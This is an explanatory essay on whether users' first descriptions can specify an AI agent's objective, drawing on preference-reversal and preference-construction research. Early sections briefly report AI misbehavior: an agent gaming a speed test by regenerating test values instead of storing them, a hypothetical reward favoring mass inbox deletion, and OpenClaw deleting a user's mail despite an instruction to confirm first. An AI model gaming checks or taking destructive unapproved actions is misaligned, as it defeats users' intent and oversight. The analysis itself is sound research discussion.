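# Do users know what they want from an AI agent before they see its trained behavior?

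## What can go wrong between a first description and a trained agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as opening files, sending messages or running code. Developers train an agent by letting it try things and adjusting it toward whatever scores well. Deciding what should score well usually starts with a *first description*, in which a user says in ordinary words what they want from the agent before seeing any of its behavior. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much people know of their own preferences before anyone asks, and software engineers have long complained that customers find out what they wanted only once they see the program. Work in both fields bears on how far a developer can rely on a first description.

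### From "clear my inbox" to a trained agent

A user might ask an agent to "clear my inbox". OpenClaw, an agent that handles mail, calendars and travel, is advertised in similar words. Its website opens with the promise that it "Clears your inbox", as Ahmed (2026) noted in the Fortune article *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. *ToolBrain* (2025) describes training small language models to answer questions about a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, using one tool to search the mail and another to read it. Before training, the agent often crashed on a simple syntax error, so a user watching it then would have learned little about what they wanted from it.

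The user's words first have to become an *objective*, which is whatever training optimizes. In the classic case this is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to the agent's situation or to an action it takes there. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the example: it earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A thermostat might end up with the policy "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". Training starts from a policy that flips the heater more or less at random and changes it, over many trials, to raise the expected value of

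r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A developer in a hurry might give the agent one point for each message that leaves the inbox. Suppose there are 1,000 messages and γ is 0.99. A policy that reads and files one message per step collects about 100 points after discounting, while a policy that selects everything and deletes it in the first step collects 1,000. Training will strongly favor the mass deletion, even though the learning algorithm is working correctly. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the stated task, and attributes it to the specification, not the algorithm.

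Developers have other ways to set an objective. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the user's description into reward functions. *Agent-R²* (2026) trains agents for office work using scores from a model that judges their output against a rubric, a written list of what good work contains.

The best-known alternative is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions and collect people's preferences between its outputs. They then use those preferences to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a given output as a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. For the inbox agent, people would look at pairs of cleared inboxes and pick the better one.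 The appeal is that nobody would have to write down what "better" meant. Lambert traces the method to problems that are hard to specify and to preferences that people often cannot express. But RLHF still assumes that the person giving feedback has desires consistent with some reward function, as set out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses.

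*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes the designers' "wishes", the "blueprint" they use to build the system, and the system's "behaviour". CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* draws the same three levels for lay readers. Rewarding every message that leaves the inbox is a gap between wish and blueprint. A gap between blueprint and behavior can arise if every newsletter in the training inboxes happened to be junk. The agent may then learn to delete all newsletters, even though the reward function correctly penalized the loss of wanted mail. Both diagnoses assume that the wish already exists. A first description comes between the wish and the blueprint, and two more things can go wrong there. The words may leave out part of the wish, or part of the wish may not have formed yet.

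### Four ways for the description to fall short

Even if training goes well, the user may be unhappy with the inbox agent because of an *unsaid requirement*, something they knew they wanted but did not mention. For example, they may have known all along that receipts must stay because their tax return depends on them. People often leave such things out because they seem too obvious to state. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, describes an agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the values its clients put in. The agent's version ran about six times faster, but it did not store the values. It regenerated the predictable ones that the speed test used. The requirements did not say that the store had to keep values, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought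 to write that down. Asking the user a question such as "Is there anything the agent must never delete?" is often enough to uncover an unsaid requirement, because they already know the answer.

In another version, the user did say it. They told the developer to keep every message that still needs an answer, and the developer encoded "needs an answer" as "unread". The agent then archives a dozen messages that the user had read but not yet answered. This is a *mistranslated requirement*, an instance of what *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls misspecification, a mistake the designer makes in implementing the task. Asking the user again would not help, since they would repeat the same correct sentence. Someone has to debug the objective by checking it against the user's description, preferably on messages where "unread" and "needs an answer" give different results.

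Suppose the agent replies to a letter of condolence with a polite two-line acknowledgment. The user is appalled and realizes that they do not want software answering personal letters. They would have reacted the same way if shown such a letter a year earlier, so the preference was stable, but they had never had occasion to notice it. This is an *unnoticed preference*. Krentsel and colleagues give a commercial example that may be of this kind, in which a manager sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Open questions are a poor way to find such preferences because the user has nothing to report. The developer has to show the user specific cases, and awkward cases are more useful than typical ones.

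An *unformed preference* is harder to deal with. A user who wants a cleared inbox may not have decided whether it should be empty or keep this week's mail sorted by sender. They may like the calm of an empty inbox if they see it first, but find it alarming after seeing the sorted one. Similarly, asking which messages the agent may delete and asking which it must keep could produce lists that contradict each other. Any way of asking influences the answer, so the remedy is for the developer to have reasons for which options they present, in what order, and in what words.

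The complaint that "users don't know what they want" can easily lump together four different problems. It is accurate only when the user hasn't noticed a preference or hasn't yet formed one. In the other two cases, the user knew the requirement, but it was left unsaid or encoded incorrectly.

Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same division in *How Systems Treat Intent*. They reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and classified each by what its design assumes about the details a user has not supplied. In the "underexpressed" case, the user has a specific answer but has not conveyed it, and the typical system proposes an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct. In the "indeterminate" case, no answer exists yet and one takes shape during the interaction, so the typical system generates candidates to choose among. They add a third case, "underconstrained", in which the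 user does not mind and any reasonable default will do. The order in which the agent files old newsletters is probably an example.

Their scheme has no separate category for unnoticed preferences, which are as settled as underexpressed ones but which the user cannot report. The omission is understandable because unnoticed and unformed preferences look alike from outside. In both cases, the user says nothing useful at first and has a firm opinion after seeing an example. They differ in whether the opinion would have been the same after a different example or a differently worded question, and a single session with one set of examples cannot show that. Ram and colleagues make the related point that an interface's follow-up question may help one user state a preference they already have and help another discover one that is not fully formed.

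Some inbox failures have nothing to do with the user's description. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it start deleting her mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when an agent's software condenses the record of a long session to make room. Ahmed adds that Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and that her real inbox was too large for the same safeguards. Yue knew what she wanted and said it plainly, so none of the four shortfalls applies, and more insight into her own preferences probably would not have saved the mail.

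### Fixed and iterative specification

A developer with a first description can set the objective before training and keep it however the agent behaves (*fixed specification*). They can also state an objective, look at the behavior it produces, revise the objective and repeat (*iterative specification*).

In the formal problem that Qian and colleagues pose, the user's description guides the generation of rewards during training. The measure of how good the resulting behavior is, which may be a person's verdict, becomes available only at evaluation. They think this sort of reward design suits specifications that are "relatively stable" and agents that people will use often enough to justify the effort of designing the reward. An inbox agent easily gets enough use, but it is much less obvious that its user's wishes are stable enough.

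For the iterative approach, Krentsel and colleagues describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a developer or an agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a set of tests, accepts it, while the requirements stay fixed. In the outer loop, people observe the program in use and may revise the requirements, the assumptions about its surroundings or the evaluator, and then the inner loop runs again. Iterative specification therefore amounts to a series of fixed specifications, and it differs from a single fixed specification because evidence from behavior may change the objective.

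Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that written requirements match what people intend, because part of the intention is tacit and people refine it as they watch the program work. They allow exceptions for closed tasks. For example, if an 8-bit adder only has to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, one line captures the whole intention. "Delete everything from this sender that is older than 90 days" is close to a closed task, while "clear my inbox" is far from one. Their argument rests on examples and earlier literature, and they don't estimate how often requirements change once people see results.

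Iteration works well when users leave out a requirement they already have, because they tend to notice the omission the first time the agent violates it. It is less clear what a revision corrects when users had not yet formed a preference, since the behavior they saw may have helped create it.

### Three umpires

How useful a single upfront statement is depends on what a preference is before anyone asks about it. The psychologist Slovic opened his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, with a baseball story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. Three umpires explain how they call pitches. One calls them as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire with a view of human values.

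If users know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table, their first description of what they want can be complete and correct. A careful interviewer will catch any requirements they leave unsaid, and a careful engineer will catch errors in translating the requirements into a training objective. After that, the objective needs revisiting only if circumstances change.

"Calling them as one sees them" means that people have real values and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The first description is then like a reading from an imperfect thermometer. Because there is a true value to measure, another reading or a different instrument can improve on the first. This view also allows for preferences that users have but haven't noticed. A developer who holds it should plan to check the first description, and can stop when the readings agree, provided they don't all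 share the same bias.

On the remaining view, people often construct their values while answering. There is then no earlier value for the description to match, and asking again does not give a more accurate reading of the same thing. Slovic quotes a paper he wrote with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein that compares survey designers to architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one. Whoever asks for a first description of an agent would likewise partly shape it.

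Researchers working on AI objectives sometimes explicitly assume that a person's values already exist. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that a person with enough time could, in principle, specify their own preferences. They distinguish not knowing the facts from not yet having worked out how to write something down. A designer may have both problems with the agent's environment, but only the second with their own preferences. This assumption is reasonable in a paper that needs a definite "true reward function" to measure catastrophe against. But if preferences are constructed, extra time does not guarantee a single true reward function, because two equally patient attempts by the same person could produce different ones.

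A single description can include both preferences the user already has and preferences they form only when asked. Slovic applies the view that people construct their preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, which leaves plenty of things that people simply know. For example, a two-sentence request might cover tax receipts, where the user probably already has a rule, and how warm an automated reply to a cousin should sound, where they probably don't have a settled view. Slovic finds the evidence most compatible with construction, chiefly because of preference reversals, in which people rank one option above another when asked one way and below it when asked in an equivalent way.

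## What do preference reversals show about stated objectives?

Gambles are convenient for testing whether a preference stays the same when the question changes, because an experimenter can set every feature of a gamble exactly. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971) describes three laboratory experiments in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced reversals. They then moved to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran their game for ten weeks with a computer and a roulette wheel. The players bought their own chips. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports that the players included a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven people who worked as dealers.

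### Two bets worth nine chips

One pair of bets from the casino has become a standard example. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Their average values are

safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9

long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9

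A player who cares only about average winnings has no reason to favor either bet. A cautious player might prefer the safer bet, and a player who wants a big win might prefer the long shot. Either preference is reasonable as long as it stays the same however the dealer asks.

Players first chose between the two bets. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price, in chips, at which they would sell it. They chose the two bets about equally often, according to Slovic's later review, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

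The pricing rules gave players a reason to be honest. After a player named a price for a bet, the dealer generated a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise, the player had to play the bet. Someone who thought a bet was worth 9 chips but asked for 14 would therefore miss an offer of 12 and gain nothing in return.

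The other favorable pairs gave similar results. Lichtenstein and Slovic collected 484 usable pairs of answers from 53 completed games by 44 people. Players chose the safer bet in 47% of these pairs, but priced the long shot higher in 81% of those cases. When they chose the long shot, they priced it higher 90% of the time. A player's choice was therefore surprisingly little help in predicting which bet they would price higher.

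Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether players had reversed their preferences because they inflated their prices, or set them high because they would rather play than sell. They used mirror-image bets that lost money on average, and players could pay the dealer to get rid of a bet. Inflated prices would have made reversals less likely here. Yet in 76% of the cases where players chose the bet with the large possible loss, they later offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet.

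### Economists try to remove the effect

Such answers are a problem for economics, which usually assumes that people rank their options and choose the best one. They can also cost people money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but values it at 9 chips and the long shot at 14. The dealer sells the player the long shot for 14, swaps it for the safer bet, which the player prefers, and buys that back for 9. The player has lost 5 chips and holds neither bet, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people who stuck to such answers, as some did, could become "money pumps" who kept paying the experimenter without ever playing a bet.

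The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, so they ran their own, which *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. Reversals remained common even though Grether and Plott added special incentives, controlled for income and task order, let participants say they were indifferent, tested for bargaining tactics and had economists conduct the sessions.

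Raising the stakes did not eliminate preference reversals. Low stakes might have explained the reversals in the casino, where 50 of the 53 games used chips worth 5 or 10 cents and players lost an average of $2.36 per game. But as Slovic recounts, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs in 1982 and still saw a substantial share of reversals. The same year, Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. His reversal rate was somewhat lower than Grether and Plott's, but far from zero. The reversals disappeared only in later experiments that put people in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

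### Why a reversal breaks one of two assumptions

Write H for the safer bet, with its high probability of winning, and L for the long shot. C_H and C_L are the prices the player puts on them. The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means "is as good as". A reversal is then the combination

H ≻ L and C_L > C_H.

Economic theory assumes *transitivity*: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes *procedure invariance*, meaning that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. For prices, this implies that someone who values a bet at 14 chips would be equally happy with the bet or with 14 chips if they had to choose. So C_H ~ H and C_L ~ L. Putting these together with the reversal, and assuming that people prefer more money to less, gives

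C_H ~ H ≻ L ~ C_L ≻ C_H.

The chain begins and ends with the same sum of money, so the person would have to prefer that sum to itself. Anyone who reverses must therefore have intransitive preferences, violate procedure invariance, or both.

To find out which, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, added a sum of cash between the two prices, such as 11 chips if the prices were 9 and 14. They asked people to choose between the cash and each bet. Someone who has already chosen the safer bet over the long shot can answer these two questions in four ways.

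| Long shot or 11 chips? | Safer bet or 11 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 11 chips | Intransitive preferences |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | Price of the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Price of the safer bet too low |
| 11 chips | Safer bet | Both prices out of line |

For example, a player who takes the 11 chips both times said that the long shot was worth 14 but gave it up for 11. The player's choices still form a sensible ranking, with the cash first, then the safer bet, then the long shot, and only the stated price of 14 conflicts with that ranking.

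Between 40 and 50% of responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals, where "overpricing" means only that people set a higher price than their choices implied. Tversky and colleagues did not assume that choices show what people truly want and that prices distort it.

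The 90% figure is worrying for anyone collecting preferences to train an agent. A developer could have spotted circular choices from the choices alone, but most people who reversed made choices that fit a single ranking. A developer who asked only for choices would therefore have missed that asking for prices gives a different ranking.

### Why the question changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward for everything else. People usually adjust too little, so starting from 79 chips leads to a higher price than starting from 12. When choosing between bets, they don't start from the amount they could win, and they focus more on the chance of winning.

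The more general idea, *scale compatibility*, is that people give a feature more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Payoffs count for more when people state a price because both are in money. Translating a probability into dollars takes extra effort and introduces error, and people who have to answer in dollars tend to focus on the dollar amounts.

If the compatibility explanation is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with prizes such as a week's pass to all the movie theaters in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% with money to 24% with the other prizes. This is good evidence for compatibility, but something else must explain the remaining reversals.

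Reversals do not depend on risk either. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one.

Another part of the explanation is the *prominence effect*, the tendency to give the most important feature more weight when choosing than when working out a trade-off. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, tested it with a problem about road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. Program X would cut them to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and Program Y to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programs, 67% picked X. Other groups saw the problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Someone who thinks X should cost $40 million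 to match Y would presumably reject it at $55 million. Judged by the values people filled in, only 4% favored X.

Program X saves 70 more lives for another $43 million, or about $614,000 per extra life. Most people who chose between the programs were apparently willing to pay that, while almost nobody who filled in the missing number was. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that people who choose look for the option that is better on what matters most, which is easy to do and justify. People who fill in a number have to work out how much of one thing they would give up for the other.

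A developer who writes a reward function for the inbox agent has to make the same kind of trade-off, for instance between minutes saved and messages lost. They could ask the user how many saved minutes would make up for one lost message, or show the user two cleared inboxes and ask which is better. If the prominence effect applies here, and the user cares most about not losing mail, the second question will lead to a heavier penalty for lost messages than the first.

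### Judging one option or two

In the reversals described so far, people answered in different forms, such as a choice and a price. Christopher Hsee and others have shown that preferences can also reverse when the form of the answer stays the same, depending on whether people see the options side by side (*joint evaluation*) or see only one (*separate evaluation*).

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with high grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the experienced one.

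Hsee attributes the reversal to some features being hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade average was at their own university, but had little idea whether 70 KY programs was a lot. Asked to rate how clear an idea they had of each, on a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. The evidence for the $2,000 gap among students who saw both candidates is statistically weak (p = 0.1), but the evidence that the gap changed between the two conditions is strong (p < 0.001).

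Another of Hsee's experiments is more convincing because he changed how easy a feature was to judge. It used two CD changers, as Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe in their review. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs with 0.01%. All 202 participants knew that less distortion was better. These are the average prices they were willing to pay:

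| What participants knew and saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Without the usual range, both changers | $228 | $204 |
| Without the usual range, one changer | $212 | $256 |
| With the usual range, both changers | $222 | $186 |
| With the usual range, one changer | $222 | $177 |

People preferred the CD changer with better sound when they compared the changers, and the one with larger capacity when they judged them separately. This reversal disappeared once Hsee told them that most changers on the market had between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion.

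The same review also gives an example of people weighing money against fairness. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbor and considered two settlements, one paying them $600 and the neighbor $800, and the other paying each side $500. When they compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues think people can tell at once that a settlement is unequal, but need a comparison to know whether $600 is good.

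For the same reason, even huge differences in quantity can have almost no effect on people's judgments. In a 1992 survey that Hsee and colleagues cite, separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. A user asked how bad it would be if an agent misfiled 20 messages a year may be just as insensitive to the number, unless they know how many messages such agents usually misfile.

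Users usually write a first description with nothing to compare against, and Hsee and colleagues note that people with no alternative in view do not automatically think of one. A first description of the inbox agent is therefore likely to focus on whether the inbox ends up empty, which anyone can judge, and to neglect error rates. This is an extrapolation, since Hsee's participants at least had one concrete option in front of them.

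But comparing options can sometimes lead to a worse choice. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home, the shopper has nothing to compare the sound with, but the speakers are still ugly. Someone who compares two agents in a demonstration and then uses only the one they picked could make the same mistake.

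### One score for each outcome

Suppose an objective gives every outcome a single score, s. If a player chooses H over L but puts a higher price on L, matching the choice requires s(H) > s(L) and matching the prices requires s(L) > s(H). No scores satisfy both, however much data the developer collects. In the casino, choices and prices disagreed in 210 of the 484 favorable pairs. Each pair gave two answers, one from the choice and one from the prices, so even a scoring function fitted separately to each player could match at most 758 of the 968 answers, or 78%.

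A developer could give the model the form of the question as an input, so that it predicts one ranking when people choose between options and another when they price them. The model would then predict people's answers better, but the agent can act on only one ranking, and someone still has to decide which. A developer who asks only one kind of question also makes that decision, perhaps without noticing. The same issue arises with the comparisons and ratings that developers collect to train AI models, which may show an *elicitation effect*, a change in the reported preference caused by how the question is asked.

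Preference reversals do not show that people have no preferences. In 1972, Lichtenstein and Slovic described judgment strategies that do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that such values exist. People with a stable preference would also produce reversals if each question biased their answers differently.

The gambling experimenters deliberately chose close calls, in which the options had equal average values but traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Their results therefore don't show that clear-cut preferences reverse. Compatibility and prominence change how much weight each feature gets, but an option that is better on some feature and no worse on any other wins with any positive weights. A user should prefer an agent that keeps their tax receipts to an otherwise identical agent that deletes them, whether they choose between the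 two or price each one.

That protection may fail when people see only one option. Hsee (1998) offered a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces and a larger set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set valued it more highly than people who saw only the larger set valued theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger. People can easily tell that the smaller set is complete, but few know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot.

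*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 participants. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the SIPS conference, reports that people who judged one option at a time again valued the lesser one more in all three studies, by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. The evidence that people prefer the better option when they see both was weaker, although that half of the finding had seemed obvious.

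## Are preferences made on the spot, or stable and waiting to be discovered?

Preference reversals don't show whether the question distorted a preference people already had or whether people formed one while answering. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers disagree about this. If users already have settled preferences, a developer can bring an agent's objective closer to them with each revision, but if users form their preferences along the way, the final objective may depend on the initial one.

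### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that consumers often have no well-defined preferences before they face a decision, because people can process only so much information. Instead, they construct preferences during the decision, using a strategy that depends on the task. For example, a shopper facing forty laptops might rule out everything above a certain price, but weigh every feature when choosing between two laptops. The two strategies could favor different laptops.

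Six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) provide striking evidence that people make preferences on the spot. In one, 55 business students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. They first wrote down whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to be honest. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

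Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, not a single one. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Asked whether they would pay $25 for the average wine, they could say yes or no. If they happen to say yes, the rare wine must be worth more than $25 too, and they price both wines accordingly. Their later answers are consistent with a first answer that was largely arbitrary.

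The other experiments used unpleasant experiences, mostly a high-pitched scream played over headphones. People could hear a sample before naming the payment they wanted for listening again, and they had no market price to fall back on. In one experiment, 90 students turned three digits of their social security number into a sum of money and said whether they would listen again for that amount. They then priced three lengths of the sound, either from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest. These were their average prices:

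| Length of sound | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Each column looks sensible, since people wanted more money for longer sounds. But the students who began with the shortest sound asked for nearly $2 more at every length. Ariely and colleagues had predicted this. People set their first price near the arbitrary number, whatever the sound's length, and then adjusted up or down from there.

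Another experiment tested whether people treated the numbers as useful information. 44 students priced three different sounds, and before each one they considered a payment of 10, 50 or 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the last sound, everyone had seen all three numbers. Those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who started at 90 asked for 63. If the students had been learning from the numbers, the order should not have mattered, or the most recent number should have counted most.

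Although the prices shifted, neither the arbitrary number nor the order made a significant difference when the 90 students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. But the effect also appeared in a further experiment without money, in which 59 people traded off the scream against drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. They would put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if an earlier question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three minutes.

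### The medium pillow

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2007), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson says he thinks his colleagues have concluded too much from findings of this kind. He accepts that context often influences choices, but he argues that much of the evidence reflects how hard people find it to judge absolute values and trade-offs, which makes them rely on whatever comparison is available. Someone may have no idea what a keyboard is worth in dollars and still definitely like it. Simonson adds that some key experiments used rather unusual tasks, and putting a price on ten minutes of screaming is arguably one of them.

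Simonson proposes that people also have *inherent preferences*, stable dispositions that exist before anything tests them. The pillow in his paper's title appealed to him immediately, which he takes as a sign of a dormant preference. In *Regarding inherent preferences*, his answer to commentators, he assumes that how much someone will like licorice, chili peppers or a Nintendo Wii is largely determined before they try it, although context may mask the disposition. The user who recoils from an automated reply to a letter of condolence could also be showing an inherent preference.

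Simonson expects inherent preferences to matter most when people experience something directly, because fewer reference points sway them then. If he is right, a user's reaction to a working agent is a better guide to what they want than anything they wrote before trying it.

In *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), Bettman, Luce and Payne replied that researchers had already acknowledged stable preferences, and that preferences can be both constructed and stable. A shopper who applies the same rule to the same shelf every week will keep making the same choice, even if they work it out afresh each time. Bettman, Luce and Payne also considered the idea of an inherent preference unclear, and argued that construction can affect how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to.

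In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies showing that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. This is the most damaging point for Simonson, who relies on experience to reveal what people really like. If the same is true of AI agents, watching an agent work will not always tell users whether they like what it does.

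A further difficulty is that it is hard to prove either side wrong. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, ask whether the pillow awakened a dormant preference or whether something in the store, which Simonson never noticed, made it attractive. They suggest that people bring general dispositions to a choice and construct the details. A shopper may always want a faster computer, for example, but work out only while shopping what that means in processor speed or number of cores. Kivetz and colleagues point to a formula that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

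V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S)

Here x is an option and S is the set of options on offer. v(x) is the option's stable value, g(x, S) is the influence of the other options, and θ is the weight of that influence. If θ is zero, context makes no difference. The disagreement is partly about how large θ is, which could vary from one kind of decision to another. But the formula has no term for a person's earlier answers, so it cannot explain why students who priced the same three sounds in a different order set different prices.

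### What markets do to reversals

Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, later proposed a way to reconcile them with stable preferences. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) set out the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out which choices satisfy them. Their answers to an unfamiliar question may be erratic at first but should become more consistent with experience. Reversals among beginners are therefore compatible with the hypothesis if they disappear as people gain experience.

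Markets are a natural place to test this because people trade repeatedly and see the results. In 1990, Chu and Chu traded against people who reversed, much like the dealer in the money pump, and found that reversals subsided. *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) compared pricing by individuals with a second-price auction, in which the winner trades at the next-best bid and so gains nothing by misstating their own price. Results were similar in the first round but differed by the fifth, when the usual lopsided pattern of reversals had disappeared from the auction. The people who set prices individually also had five rounds, so repetition was not enough by itself.

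The lopsidedness distinguishes a systematic effect from carelessness. In the casino, players who chose the safer bet reversed far more often than those who chose the long shot. *Preference Reversals* (2010) observes that stable preferences combined with simple errors would not produce that pattern. Reversals that run about equally in both directions are much easier to explain as slips. To support Plott, the auction only had to remove the lopsidedness, not every reversal.

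But a market can also remove inconsistencies by giving people something to copy. Ariely and colleagues ran an auction for their annoying sounds with 53 students in eight groups. The students first considered a payment of either 10 cents or $1. For a 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within seven of the eight groups, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not move toward each other. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. The students had learned to agree with the others in their group, who had all seen the same arbitrary number.

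Penalties for inconsistency have a similar weakness as evidence for discovery. A player who prefers the safer bet but prices the long shot higher will lose money to a dealer who trades on the contradiction. The player can stop the losses either by lowering that price or by deciding that they prefer the long shot after all.

### How preferences settle and how they fade

In *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), Hoeffler and Ariely think people construct preferences on the spot when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. Someone buying their first baby stroller may not know whether they want a heavy one, which seems steadier, or a light one, which is easier to maneuver. A parent who has already pushed a heavy stroller around knows which of the two they want.

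Hoeffler and Ariely tested what sort of experience helps by introducing 84 students to annoying sounds that earned them points toward their pay. Some students only read descriptions of the sounds, and others also heard them. Two more groups chose between pairs of sounds and heard the ones they picked. One of these groups had easy choices, because one option in each pair was plainly worse, while the other had to trade off loudness, duration and points. All the students then made 45 choices before rating the sounds, and Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often the choices contradicted the ratings.

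They conclude that hard choices did the most to stabilize preferences. But none of their planned comparisons between groups found a significant difference in the total number of contradictions, so the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The result for confidence is clearer. Students who started with easy choices were more confident than those who started with hard ones (p < 0.001), but showed no sign of being more consistent. A user who has answered only easy questions about an agent could likewise feel sure of preferences they have barely examined.

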